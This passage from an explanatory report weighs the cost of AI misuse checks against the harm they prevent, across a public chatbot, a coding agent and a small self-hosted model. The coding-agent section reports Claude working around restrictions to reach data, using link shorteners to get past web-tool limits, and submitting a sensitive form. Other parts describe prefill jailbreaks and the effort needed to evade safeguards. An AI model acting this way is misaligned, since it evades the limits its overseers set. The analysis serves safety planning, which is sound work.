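Only the product of $h$ and $H$ matters, so the developer doesn't need to know them separately. The probe-led check is worth buying if the remaining harm costs more than $875 per million requests. That could be one loss of $875, or an even chance of losing $1,750. For extremely rare catastrophes, even the product is hard to estimate, because no test could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance per request from one a hundred times smaller. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the larger chance gives an expected loss of $10,000 per million requests, which easily justifies the check. The smaller chance gives an expected loss of $100, and the check costs too much.

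### False alarms and waiting time

False alarms account for $500 of the $700 that the probe-led check costs per million requests. Halving the compute would save $100, while halving the false-positive rate would save $250.

One dollar may be a reasonable guess at what a wrong refusal costs a chatbot user who has to rephrase a question, but it is far too low for some professionals. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack. If a wrong refusal costs such a team $1,000, the same check is worth running only if each harmful case costs more than about $625,000. Oathout and colleagues also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

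The cost per request should also include the user's time. In the running example, critique and revision delays the complete answer by 14 seconds. At $30 an hour, that delay costs nearly 12 cents, about four times the price of the extra tokens. Including it raises the cost of the loop to about $147,000 per million requests, which is not worth paying even at $100,000 per case. A check that runs after the answer is delivered avoids the delay, although it may prevent less of the loss.

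### Three worked deployments

The table applies the rule to a public chatbot, a coding agent that can change a company's live systems, and an 8-billion-parameter model on a company's own server. The agent's figures are per task, assuming the system checks 30 actions in each.

| Input | Public chatbot | Coding agent | Small self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm left after training, $h$ | 1 in a million (guess) | 2 in 100,000 (from tests under unusual conditions) | 0.83 in a million (partly a guess) |
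| Share stopped, $r$ | 80% (guess) | 83% (measured on 52 cases) | 39% (measured on plain requests) |
| Loss per case, $H$ | $10,000 (guess) | $50,000 (guess) | $1,000 (guess) |
| Cost of check, $c$ | $0.0002 (estimate) | $0.15 (guess) | $0.0003 (calculated) |
| False alarms, $f$ | 0.05% (from live refusals) | 0.12 per task (from measured rate) | 0.1% (guess) |
| Cost of false alarm, $F$ | $1 (guess) | $1 (guess) | $1 (guess) |
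| Loss prevented | $0.008 | $0.83 | $0.0003 |
| Total cost | $0.0007 | $0.27 | $0.0013 |
| Worth buying? | Yes | Yes | No |

### The public chatbot

If one in 10,000 requests to the chatbot asked for serious misuse and the model complied with 1% of those, it would give one harmful answer per million requests. The 1% is close to the best models' result in the cyberattack test, but the share of requests is a guess. A successful scam might cause a loss of $10,000.

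The probe-led check prevents harm worth about 11 times its cost, so it would still be worth buying if the guesses for $h$ and $H$ were quite far off. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the expected harm would be between $100 and $1 million per million requests. The check is worth buying over nearly all of that range, but adding critique and revision is worthwhile only when the expected harm is above $300,000.

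Self-report could cover harms that the probe does not target. It costs at most $0.002 per request to run, but people must also review its flags. With a false-positive rate of 1% and reviewers who earn $40 an hour and spend three minutes on each flag, false alarms cost $20,000 per million requests, while self-report prevents at most $7,800 in losses. If the company groups flags by account and people read only one in a hundred, the total cost falls to about $2,200 per million requests. Self-report is then worth buying even if it prevents only half as much harm.

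Whether the check is worth paying for also depends on whose losses count. If a scam costs its victim $10,000 and the chatbot's owner only $100 in support and lost business, the owner's expected loss is $100 per million requests. The owner would save money by leaving the check out, although the public would be worse off.

### The coding agent

Failure rates for agents are even harder to estimate. The figure of 2 in 100,000 comes from Anthropic's search for models that had broken into real systems. Waxell, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. With so few incidents, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 0.4 to 6 in 100,000. The conditions were also unusual because Anthropic ran these tests without the usual cyber safeguards. If incidents are a tenth as common in ordinary coding work, the check prevents only about 8 cents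 of losses per task and is worth buying only if an incident costs more than about $163,000.

A developer also has to pair each failure rate with the loss from that kind of failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. If such slips happened in one task in 1,000, multiplying that rate by the $50,000 cost of a wrecked database would give an expected loss of $50 per task. That figure would justify almost any check, but it would be meaningless because it combines the rate of minor slips with the cost of a much worse failure.

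The rule can also help decide how strict the check should be. Using only the stricter first stage of Claude Code's classifier for all 30 actions would prevent another 10 cents of losses per task but add about $2.43 in false alarms. If one irreversible action carries nearly all the risk, using the stricter setting for that action alone would prevent most of the same losses and add 8 cents in false alarms, so it is narrowly worth doing.

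Limiting what the agent can do may be a better use of money than any check. If the company keeps backups that the agent cannot delete, and these reduce the loss from $50,000 to $5,000, the classifier costs 27 cents but prevents only 8 cents of losses. The classifier is a much better buy for an agent with broad access to live systems and no such backups.

### The small self-hosted model

A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would add 50% to the compute of the 8-billion-parameter model. Progressive Self-Reflection, in which the model pauses to evaluate its partial answer, would add about 11% if the cache is kept. That is about $0.0003 per request if cost is proportional to model size.

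How much harm the check prevents depends on what users request. On plain harmful requests, Phan and colleagues found that it reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance rate from 0.83% to 0.51%, a recall of 39%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the check is worth paying for only if each harmful answer costs more than about $4,100. It probably isn't worth paying for in a shop's customer-service bot, whose worst answers are mostly embarrassing.

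The calculation changes if a company instead hosts the same model for the public and lets customers write the beginning of its answers. Attacks that use this feature succeeded 77.5% of the time without the check and 5.9% with it. If one request in 10,000 is such an attack, the check is worth buying if each success costs more than about $18. However, $H$ should include only the losses that the check prevents. A blocked attacker can download the same model and run it elsewhere, so the host may protect its own reputation without preventing much harm to anyone else.

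For a small operator, an engineer's time can cost more than the check. One eight-hour day at $150 an hour costs $1,200, which adds $0.0033 to each request over a year at 1,000 requests a day. That is more than ten times the cost of the compute, and it raises the threshold for the customer-service bot from $4,100 to about $14,000. At a million requests a day, the same work adds almost nothing to the cost of each request.

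### Replacing the guesses

The developer can measure $c$ and $f$ within days by running the check on real traffic without acting on its results, and can estimate $r$ by planting known attacks. The remaining inputs are harder to estimate. If $h$ is one in a million, reviewers measuring it directly would have to read about three million conversations to expect three cases. There is no standard figure for $H$. When Anthropic proposed its scale for jailbreak severity, it noted that the field had no agreed framework, and a severity score still doesn't convert into dollars.

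Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, suggest a way to rely less on guesses about attackers. In their example, a developer pays testers to attack the safeguards, estimates the effort needed to evade them, and uses that estimate in a quantitative model of the risk.

Treating a check as something that raises an attacker's costs is more realistic than assuming it has a fixed recall. Anthropic's testers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the company's probe-led system. At $50 an hour, that is about $87,000 of work, enough to discourage a scammer who expects to make $10,000 but perhaps not a well-funded group planning a major attack. Once somebody publishes the method, the next attacker pays almost nothing, so the developer has to repeat the estimate whenever a new jailbreak spreads.
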